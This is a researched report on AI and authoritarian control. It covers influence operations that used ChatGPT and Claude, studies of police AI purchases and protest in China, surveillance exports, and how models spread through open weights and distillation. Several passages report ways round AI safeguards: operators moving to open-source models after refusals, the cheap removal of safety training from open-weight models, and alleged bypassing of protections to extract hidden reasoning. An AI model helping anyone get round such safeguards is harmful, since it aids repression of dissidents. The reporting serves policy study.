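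The same report describes a failed attempt to discredit Sanae Takaichi shortly before she became Japan's prime minister. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and it refused. The user later returned with a status update suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views. In another update, the user recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which had received over 300 shares or comments.

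The GoLaxy papers, internal documents that Vanderbilt University researchers made public in August 2025, suggest a more precise approach. They describe a system that collects social media posts, profiles individuals and writes messages for fake personas to send them. GoLaxy is a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The researchers said it had been active in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but they had no evidence of a campaign in the United States. GoLaxy denied building bot networks or doing election work. The papers are good evidence of what the company was trying to build, but a firm that wants government contracts has reason to overstate what its product can do.

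### Critics abroad

OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure of China's operations. This is persuasive where the target is a single person, because a campaign against an exiled journalist succeeds if the journalist stops writing, even if nobody else sees the campaign.

Transnational repression is the pursuit of critics who live abroad. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes "coercion-by-proxy", in which a state threatens critics' relatives at home, as one of the most psychologically devastating tactics of such repression. The paper also warns that technology companies disclose so little that outsiders struggle to tell when AI is involved.

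Many of the tactics in the Chinese status reports don't need AI. Operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone, and posed as US immigration officials to warn another critic that their statements had broken the law. AI helped the operators translate, profile targets and forge screenshots to support false complaints to social media platforms. The user claimed that some targets had posted less or given up, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI did find that X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, as the user had claimed, but he was still posting.

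Generative AI's biggest effect is to reduce the number of people and language skills an operation needs. Anthropic describes a Chinese government-aligned operator who spoke no Arabic but used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect, translated the replies and, in the role of an expert, checked the messages for mistakes. It also used messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to profile people who might be vulnerable to pressure because of debt, disillusionment or separation from their families. Part of this was conventional espionage against armed groups, but the same operator also planned bot attacks and mass complaints against Uyghur journalists abroad. In China, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs once had many teams of analysts. Now a single office with an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations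 a month.

The operator in Syria also picked out people with relatives in Xinjiang. A model can find mentions of such relatives in a chat log, but the threat depends on police who can reach them in person. Exiles whose families have also left are much harder to coerce in this way, even if the software improves.

Claude refused some of the operator's requests, including one to create fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic banned the accounts, but bans don't necessarily end an operation. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen some operators move to open-source models when its safeguards got in their way, and Mali's government ended up running its interception platform locally on other models.

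Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, call on AI companies to do more to stop repressive governments from misusing their models. They want companies to improve detection and refusal, disclosure and notification, and the preservation of evidence. Refusals affect only operators who still use the company's model, but a warning to someone named on a target list would remain useful after the operator switched models. Every case in the article comes from Anthropic's report, as *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) points out, so the article does not independently confirm that report.

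## Does AI help authoritarian governments stay in power?

Using cameras and language models to find critics helps a government stay in power only if it reduces protest and less protest makes the rulers safer. The second condition is plausible because protest has become more dangerous to dictators. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that protests brought down 16% of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000 and 23% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. Over the same periods, the share that fell to coups dropped from about a third to 9%.

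### Police purchases and protest in China

The most detailed measurements come from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. It listed 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (of a boycott, for example) in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI.

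Police in the average prefecture, an administrative area between a county and a province, signed 1.7 of these contracts a quarter. When unrest rose by about 18 events (one standard deviation), police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations). They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

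This pattern doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a bigger police budget. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on police budgets. They had a program choose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest. In the main estimate, purchases rose by 0.38 standard deviations after the unrest that weather predicted. The method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, so the main estimate is on the high side.

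Weather predicted unrest well only in combination with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, since a storm can't stop a protest that nobody was planning. This weakens the test, because protests elsewhere can alarm local police as well as inspire local crowds. The economists adjust for anything that affected the whole country in a given quarter, which removes much of this problem.

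Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protest. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where police had already bought more AI. Measured in standard deviations, and leaving out a tiny direct effect of AI, their main result is:

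change in unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × police AI

In prefectures with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the same change in weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the weather's effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the software matters.

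### How convincing the result is

Unlike the weather, the amount of AI that police buy is not close to random. A police force that buys AI may also recruit informers or detain more people, and those measures could be dampening protest instead. The economists tested several such alternative explanations. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no detectable effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. Adjusting for police hiring barely changed the result. But the tests can't rule out methods that leave no public record, such as informers or pressure on families.

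The estimate is also imprecise, and two of its four versions pass only a lenient test of statistical significance. In addition, GDELT counts only what news outlets report. If officials who buy AI are also better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if actual unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, even though some of these are more sensitive than others. These points make the problem less likely but don't rule it out.

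In average weather, an extra standard deviation of police AI reduced unrest by less than 0.01 standard deviations. AI seems to have dampened flare-ups, but the study doesn't show that it made China much calmer overall. That helps reconcile the result with a trend cited in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). The China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital control has tightened. People still protest over unpaid wages and seized land, and there might have been even more protests without the surveillance.

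### What the contracts did for companies

Beraja and colleagues also studied firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of these additional products were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. The same economists examined this trade in a later study.

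Any government customer might have helped these firms, so the economists compared them with firms that won non-police contracts in places with as much unrest. The firms with police contracts still gained more, but in one version of the analysis, which adjusts for the size of the firm and the contract, the difference could be due to chance. The count also gives minor and major products equal weight.

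If the finding is right, a government can repress its people without holding back the country's AI industry. Unrest leads police to buy AI, the sales help firms develop better products, and the police can then buy those too. The economists call this mutual support between government and industry "AI-tocracy." They don't think it is inevitable, since a ruler who seizes companies or frightens their founders could still drive innovation away.

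### From buying support to arresting opponents

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) considers a ruler who knows that the population includes a few radical opponents and many mildly discontented people, but can't tell them apart. The ruler has to spend on welfare and other public services for everyone so that the moderates don't join when the radicals call for a protest. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than paying for everyone's goodwill.

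Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police programme that reached different places at different times. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared how spending and arrests changed in places with and without a completed system, which cancels out any permanent differences between them.

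After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties with the system, depending on the statistical method. Welfare spending grew more slowly there and ended up about 31 million yuan per county below what the comparison predicted. After the second phase, pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, against an average of 0.13 per county. The evidence on public services is mixed. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils didn't change measurably.

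Xu used awards that the Ministry of Public Security gave to about 40 police bureaus to infer which places had finished the first phase. Those bureaus may already have been more zealous or better funded, and their spending might have grown faster anyway. The larger limitation for this question is that the system Xu studied involved little AI. The first phase consisted mostly of databases, and the data end in 2017, when facial recognition was still new to the system. The study is therefore evidence about what rulers do with better information, which AI is one way to get.

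The effect on arrests may not last. By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than the other counties. Xu couldn't tell whether police had already arrested most dissidents or the remaining ones had learned to hide.

### Digital repression scores

Comparisons between countries rely mostly on experts' ratings. Frantz and colleagues built an index of digital repression from six ratings of how far each government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, filters and shuts down the internet, and promotes social media platforms that it controls. In dictatorships between 2001 and 2017, a one-point rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%.

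Frantz and colleagues found that governments that increased digital repression also tended to torture and kill more opponents, perhaps because a government that can identify its opponents has more people to arrest. By contrast, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because technology would let them stop unrest before it began.

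None of the six ratings records whether a government used AI. Cambodia's government temporarily blocked Facebook in 2013, shut internet cafés in one province and later set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. None of these steps required AI. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, but the government also used force against protesters.

The same problem affects the scores that Feldstein and Joshi report for 2021 to 2025. They call AI a big factor in the rise of the world average from 0.12 to 0.16, but a country's score also rises when a minister orders phone companies to cut off the internet. The scores also cover democracies, and they rose in the United States, Argentina and Italy. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would need a separate record of who uses it, like the police contracts that Beraja and colleagues collected.

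### What frightened people hide

Xu's theory assumes that rulers can learn what people think through surveillance. But people who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a ruler can't easily distinguish loyalty from silence. The economist Timur Kuran calls this "preference falsification". It affects AI too, because a model can learn only from what people are willing to say.

Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study by Eddie Yang, who tested whether AI helps authoritarian governments, using an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The more past censorship and repression there was, the less accurate the AI was as a censor. Its accuracy fell most during crises, when people revealed what they really thought, and adding more data did not easily fix the problem. Newer language models may be less affected because they also learn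 from text written in freer countries, but no model can find opinions that nobody has written down.

A government that learns little from surveillance may still benefit from it if people believe they are being watched. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could be watching any inmate at any moment. Rulers and technology companies exaggerate what AI can do, and people censor themselves as a result. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* suggests that a little surveillance might be enough. If police identify enough of a protest's organisers the day before, and the organisers know it, the protest may never form.

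According to a talk announcement in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu found in experiments that both digital and in-person surveillance discouraged people from participating in politics. A national survey and a study of the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion supported the finding.

Researchers disagree about how long the fear lasts. Xu expects digital surveillance to spread without much resistance because people find it less intrusive than human informers. Carrozza and colleagues suspect that digital surveillance erodes trust in the government, and they cite research linking low trust to more protest. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as people get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue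 that fear can suddenly turn into anger when people see the system fail, surprising rulers who mistook silence for loyalty.

### Iran in January 2026

In January 2026, millions of Iranians protested across all 31 provinces, in what Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as the largest protests since the 1979 Islamic Revolution. The dress-code cameras didn't keep people at home, and the government ended the uprising by mass killing, with live ammunition and the help of foreign Shia militias.

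Identifying protesters deters those who expect to be punished individually, but that threat is less credible when millions march together. The government then has to rely on force, which requires people willing to use it. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (*Journal of Democracy*, October 2026), Lian argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because those who carry out a ruler's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. In Iran, enough of them obeyed. Machines that could take over their work would remove the government's dependence on their obedience.

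The uprising is strong evidence that surveillance can't reliably prevent mass protest, but much weaker evidence that surveillance is useless. Nobody knows how many smaller protests the cameras had discouraged, or whether the uprising would have come sooner without them.

### Phones and AI as tools of protest

Some governments have lost power to opponents who used digital technology well. Feldstein and Joshi describe how young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used their phones to spread anger about nepotism and self-dealing, and forced out their countries' leaders. In Hungary, exposing official corruption and opening channels outside the state-controlled media helped defeat a powerful incumbent in an election.

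These cases are limited evidence about how AI affects dictatorships. The protesters relied mainly on phones and social media, which were already helping to bring down dictators in Egypt and Tunisia in 2011. It is also unclear whether all three countries were dictatorships. For 2000 to 2017, the list of dictatorships that Frantz and colleagues use includes Bangladesh from 2014 and Nepal from 2002 to 2006, but not Hungary.

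AI may still help protesters, as social media did. In an interview for Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Molly Roberts recalled that many people had expected social media to be purely democratising. It helped both organisers and governments, depending on when and how they used it and who used it better, and she expects the same of AI. Governments do start with an advantage, because anyone can download a model but protesters can't get the police's identity records or camera feeds.

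### Whether governments last longer

Frantz and colleagues tested directly whether digital repression is linked to regime survival. In their data, 41 dictatorships collapsed between 2001 and 2017, and the average risk of collapse was 3.7% a year. Dictatorships that scored one point higher on digital repression had a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly a third.

But when the researchers compared each dictatorship with itself over time, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. This comparison is more informative than the one between countries, because a well-organised ruling party may both survive longer and censor more without either causing the other. The difference between countries was also no longer significant under two other common statistical methods. However, with only 41 collapses, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate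 effect, and their data end before governments began using language models.

The evidence is therefore strongest for the most direct effects. AI helps police identify people they are already looking for, and surveillance deters some people from political activity. There is also reasonably good evidence that police use of AI reduces local unrest in China. But it isn't established that these effects have kept any government in power that would otherwise have fallen. The studies of China can't settle this, because the same party ruled every prefecture throughout.

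Carrozza and colleagues think AI may matter more in countries that are only partly authoritarian. China built its surveillance on decades of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. A government without those institutions can now buy much of the surveillance technology ready-made.

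## How surveillance systems are sold to other governments

A government can buy cameras, face recognition and software for linking records from a foreign supplier in one package, which sellers call a "safe city" or "smart city" system. A typical purchase in Africa includes 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. The supplier connects the cameras to a data centre and a control room. The supplier's software recognises faces and number plates and can check them against identity registers, driving licences and phone records.

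Chinese suppliers usually include training and technical support with the surveillance systems they sell, and Chinese state-linked banks often lend buyers the money, Wairagala Wakabi says in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*. Wakabi co-edited a 2026 study of these systems in 11 African countries. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) illustrates how China Eximbank, a state bank, might lend $250 million on condition that the buyer orders cameras from Hikvision and a control centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services.

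The package suits a state with few engineers because the government doesn't have to design a network, train a recognition model or make databases work together. The state provides identity records and police officers, and the loan postpones most of the cost. But the buyer depends on the supplier for maintenance and upgrades, and parts designed to work together are expensive to replace one at a time. Some buyers do switch, though replacing thousands of street cameras would be harder than replacing a system for screening travellers. Kenya bought an AI system of that kind from the Swiss company Travizory in 2023 and reportedly replaced it in 2025, according to CIVICUS's *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*.

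This dependence gives the supplier some control after the sale. A supplier could stop updating a system that police were misusing, though it would lose income. Open-weight models will weaken the supplier's control over the software but not over the cameras.

### How many governments have them

Feldstein's 2019 index, an early attempt at a worldwide count, found 64 countries using face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Carnegie report says facial recognition and AI surveillance spreading faster than thought*. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) found 97 countries with at least one of four tools: face recognition, smart-city sensors, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media. More than half of these countries (52) were democracies.

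Other counts differ mainly because they define the technology differently. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) found Chinese policing and surveillance platforms in at least 80 countries. Huawei said in 2019 that it had installed its Safe City systems in 700 cities across more than 100 countries and regions, according to LSE (2022), though a company has an obvious reason to use a broad definition. *Facial recognition around the world*, by the consumer-research site Comparitech, found that three-quarters of the governments it covers use face recognition on a large scale.

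These numbers measure where the technology is, not how police use it. Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* (2022), the source of the count of 97, doesn't distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses. A country that scans passports at one airport could count the same as one that tracks dissidents across its capital.

### Who buys from China and from the United States

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the trade. The researchers started with the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's 2019 bibliography, of which only 313 described actual deals. They then searched company websites and news reports, and added firms from a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, and the United States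 had 215. The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies.

| Average deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more overall, partly because they are richer. To separate wealth from political demand, the economists adjusted for national income and distance, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as lasers. A country's political system made almost no difference to whether China sold it those other products. But China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was close to zero.

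Chinese aid doesn't explain why China's surveillance AI exports favour autocracies and weak democracies, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy the technology. American restraint doesn't seem to explain it either. Three of the 23 US companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such sales, the first in 2018, but China's exports favoured these governments before then too, though less strongly.

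The study covers only deals that companies or journalists made public. It also includes sales to private firms, which may pass the technology to a government or may use it only for their own security, such as guarding a warehouse. The economists knew the value of only about 5% of the deals. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese contracts and $21.5 million for others, so counting deals without weighting them by value probably doesn't distort the comparison much.

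### Purchases during unrest and what happened afterwards

Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. They found no similar rise in the years before or after, in mature democracies, in purchases of American surveillance AI, or in purchases of other advanced technology from China. Chinese arms sales followed much the same pattern, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not.

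The economists take the absence of an earlier rise as a sign that unrest caused the purchases. That is plausible, but the statistical evidence is borderline, and annual data can't show whether protests or a contract came first in the same year. The measure of unrest is also very broad. One of the study's sample headlines reports that police in Laos had arrested eight activists who were planning a protest. If arrests count as unrest, some of the link may come from governments that had already begun a crackdown and were buying equipment for it.

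The economists measured the quality of institutions with an index of whether elections were fair, peaceful and open to monitors, and whether the media were biased. They compared its level in 2005–2007 with that at the end of the 2010s. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that had bought more from China during unrest saw a larger decline. An increase of one standard deviation in purchases was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 points, or about one standard deviation of the index among such countries.

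Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government tightening control may both buy cameras and weaken elections, and they don't claim that the technology caused this decline. Countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest showed a decline of similar size, which supports this reading, although that estimate is much less certain. Even if the equipment did cause the decline, Chinese equipment would not appear to be unusually harmful.

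The study also found that only one of the 21 countries that bought the most surveillance technology from China during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in nine. Even a stronger result would not show whether surveillance prevented democracy or the most determined autocrats bought the most of it.

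### Egypt's new capital

Egypt is building a new capital outside Cairo at an estimated cost of $59 billion. Afef Abrougui describes its surveillance system in Roberts and Mare's *Digital Surveillance in Africa* (2025). More than 6,000 cameras from Honeywell, an American company, feed a control centre whose software is meant to monitor crowds, spot theft and flag "suspicious people or objects". The city is planned for more than 6.5 million residents, who are meant to use one app for public services. A spokesperson for the state-owned developer valued the systems at $31 million, although nobody has disclosed the full contract. That is about 0.05% of the city's estimated cost, so surveillance is a minor expense for a government building a city from scratch.

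The government says its new cities will ease congestion and provide housing. Critics quoted by Abrougui believe President Sisi wants to prevent another uprising like that of 2011, when protesters occupied Cairo's Tahrir Square. A software engineer who had bought a flat in the new capital did not object to the cameras. He said he trusted the government and expected the systems to make life easier.

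The French company Morpho won a contract for Egypt's biometric identity cards in 2014, and another French company, Nexa, sold Egypt equipment for intercepting calls and messages for €10 million. Chinese companies also supplied Egypt, according to the South China Morning Post. If the United States had banned the Honeywell sale, Egypt could have bought cameras from several other suppliers.

### Nigeria, Zambia and the uncertain sums

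Wakabi and Tony Roberts, his co-author on the 2026 African study, estimate that the 11 countries spent at least $2 billion. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that, by their figures, the three largest buyers were Nigeria (over $470 million), Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million). Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $350 per person, while Nigeria spent about $2. Huawei and ZTE provide cameras that recognise faces and number plates in the Nigerian cities of Lagos and Abuja, according to the Institute of Development Studies, the British research centre that published the study.

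The totals are rough. Roberts and Wakabi found no figures for two of the 11 countries and incomplete accounts for the rest, so they consider $2 billion an underestimate. But some earlier figures may have been too high. In 2025 the same research network reported that Zambia had spent over $350 million. The 2026 study also covered Zambia but did not rank it above Kenya, which came third with $219 million. Either the researchers had no usable figure for Zambia in 2026 or they had revised it sharply downwards.

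Roberts and Wakabi found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. The evidence of political use varies in strength. Wakabi says that Uganda and Zimbabwe use face recognition to identify activists and protesters, including after protests have ended. Inter Press Service reports only that critics of Zimbabwe's government fear such targeting. In Mozambique, researchers found cameras in areas where the opposition was strong, which is suspicious but could also reflect where most people live.

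A government that owns a safe-city system can still lose power. Since 2021, voters have removed the ruling party in Zambia, Senegal and Mauritius, which are three of the 11 buyers.

### Suppliers outside China

Germany was the second-largest exporter of smart-city systems in the trade data, with 124 deals compared with China's 158. American companies also sell to police abroad. CIVICUS cites reports from 2024 that police forces in Brazil, Colombia, Chile and other countries in the region were using face recognition from Clearview AI. A British company won a contract to provide video analysis and face recognition in Phuket, Thailand.

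Israeli companies sell police software and spyware, and some governments have agreed to restrict spyware. Surveillance exports can also serve ordinary law enforcement. One Israeli deal in the trade data helped Brazil's federal police seize assets from drug traffickers. Russia's best-known surveillance export is equipment built to a standard called SORM, which connects security services directly to phone and internet networks. Several former Soviet states use versions of it. SORM doesn't need AI, but a government could use a language model to read what SORM collects.

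### Supplier push and buyer demand

China's government promotes these sales through police training, security agreements and loans. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recorded nearly 900 Chinese training courses for foreign police and security forces between 2000 and 2025, in at least 138 countries. China has also signed at least 205 police and security agreements since 2006, according to the Strauss Center. Officers who have trained in China are likely to know Chinese equipment best, and a government with little cash will choose Chinese suppliers if the loan it needs is tied to them.

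Sales also depend on demand from the buying government. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) argues that local officials actively drive adoption and that outsiders too often treat African governments as passive recipients. Greitens found signs of both Chinese strategy and local demand, since countries were more likely to adopt Chinese systems if they mattered strategically to China or had high crime rates. Of five African countries in an earlier Institute of Development Studies report, only Malawi turned down a Chinese safe-city package.

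The timing of purchases suggests that a government's own demand determines when it buys surveillance systems, while finance and diplomacy help determine which supplier it chooses. If so, restrictions by one exporting country would more often send buyers to a supplier elsewhere than prevent a sale. They could still prevent a sale to a poor government that can't buy without a loan, because few lenders offer terms like China's.

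### Elected governments as users

British police scan passers-by with live face recognition. Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). In London, 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026 led to 44 arrests, about one per 39,000 scans. London's police first used the technology at a protest in May 2026. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* says that Parliament has passed no law specifically authorising it, and that watch lists have included children as young as 12.

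In March 2025 the US State Department announced a programme called "Catch and Revoke". CIVICUS says it uses AI to search social media, news and websites that publish activists' personal details for foreign students whose visas could be revoked over pro-Palestinian activism. The targets had not necessarily committed a crime, and losing a visa can mean having to leave the country. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government's wider policy of targeting non-citizens for such speech was unconstitutional.

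A starting point for separating lawful use from abuse is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which almost every state has ratified. CIVICUS Lens' *Facial recognition* notes that it forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. Under the usual test, which Wakabi applies, surveillance must have a basis in law, be necessary for a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it. Roberts accepts that tracking terrorists and the most serious criminals can pass this test, but not filming everyone in a city. A written law isn't enough, because a government can write one that exempts its own police. Brazil's data protection law, for example, doesn't cover public safety, and a monitoring project has documented 535 face-recognition projects in the country.

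Sania and colleagues propose looking at practices instead of types of government. They list six marks of authoritarian practice:

- rulers control the means of force;
- oversight weakens;
- safeguards exist only on paper;
- the state monopolises or manipulates information;
- police act against people before they have done anything;
- officials exclude particular groups from rights that others have.

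Catch and Revoke fits the last of these well because it used immigration status to punish constitutionally protected speech. Scanning a crowd for a wanted murderer fits none of them if a court can review the watch list and police delete everyone else's data. Sania and colleagues chose only six systems, several of them already controversial, so their sample can't show how common these practices are in democracies or autocracies. They also warn that when many agencies and companies share a system, as with America's number-plate cameras, each can leave responsibility for misuse to the others.

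## How advanced AI models spread to new users and states

A general-purpose model spreads more easily than a surveillance system because it is a file that can be copied, and anyone with an account can collect its answers. It can reach a new user or state in five ways.

| Route | What the recipient gains | What it still lacks | Can the supplier undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of the model | The weights, and control over changes | Yes, by closing the account |
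| Published weights | The model itself, to copy and alter | Chips to run it, and usually the training data and code | No |
| Distillation | Some of the original's skills | Skills the original didn't reveal | No, but it can try to stop further copying |
| Theft | The weights, or the method for producing them | Chips, and for a stolen method also data and staff | No |
| Independent rediscovery | The skill, and people who can extend it | Time, since it arrives later | There is no supplier |

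### Hosted access and published weights

A developer that hosts its model can raise the price, change the model or close a customer's account. Anthropic suspended customers' access to Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US government order, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A developer can't take back what customers have already made with the model, such as software or a million saved answers.

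Once a model's weights are public, its developer can rely only on the licence and the model's safety training to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions that Meta's licence banned military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway. Safety training is also easy to remove. In a November 2026 joint report with another committee, the US House Homeland Security Committee estimated that stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

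The home-rental company Airbnb shows how much a recipient of an AI model can gain. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises the committees' report, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on servers in the United States. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has not paid a Chinese developer for these models.

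A recipient still needs enough chips to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and was the largest open-weight model yet when Moonshot published it on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than any single AI chip can hold in memory. Running the most capable open models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A security ministry can easily afford that. Few individuals can, but they can rent the model from a cloud company that hosts it.

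### How distillation works and what it leaves out

A distiller sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Ten million answers averaging 2,000 tokens each would cost $300,000 at $15 per million tokens. The distiller avoids most of what the original developer spent on training runs, expert feedback and failed experiments, but it still needs a competent model to start from and chips to train it on.

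The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's answers. In 2025 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and filter training data, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*. A grade contains less information than a full answer, but it lets the weaker model learn from its own attempts.

A developer that distills a stronger model can copy only what that model's outputs reveal. It doesn't get the weights, training data or methods, so it can't repeat the process that will produce the next model. It learns little about subjects it didn't ask about or questions the stronger model refused to answer, and it can't copy a model that outsiders can't use yet.

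People disagree about how much these limits matter. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can appear to match it on some tests. Lebovic replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. A distilled model can in principle overtake the original on problems with checkable answers. Once it has learned enough from the original to solve some of them, its developer can train it further by having it attempt the rest and rewarding correct answers.

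### The accusations and the defences

MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that in April 2026 the White House alleged that China was running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. House committees later wrote that major Chinese developers had collected American models' answers through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from.

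The most specific accusation concerns Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. He also said the company had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". US rules bar Chinese firms from buying those chips. Nvidia's chief executive responded that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia has a commercial interest in the matter, and his policy argument doesn't address whether the accusation is true. When Moonshot published K3's weights a few days later, it had not disclosed which chips it used for training.

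The evidence against Zhipu is thinner. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, and that Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment. Distillation without permission can break a developer's terms of service, but it is not in itself a crime. The American developers making such claims also compete with the firms they accuse. Gizmodo mocked OpenAI for complaining about copying after it had taken content from across the web without permission.

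Developers can ban suspicious accounts, but a distiller's questions look much like a customer's. Developers can also hide a model's written reasoning, which is more useful to a distiller than the answer alone. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its protections to extract this reasoning.

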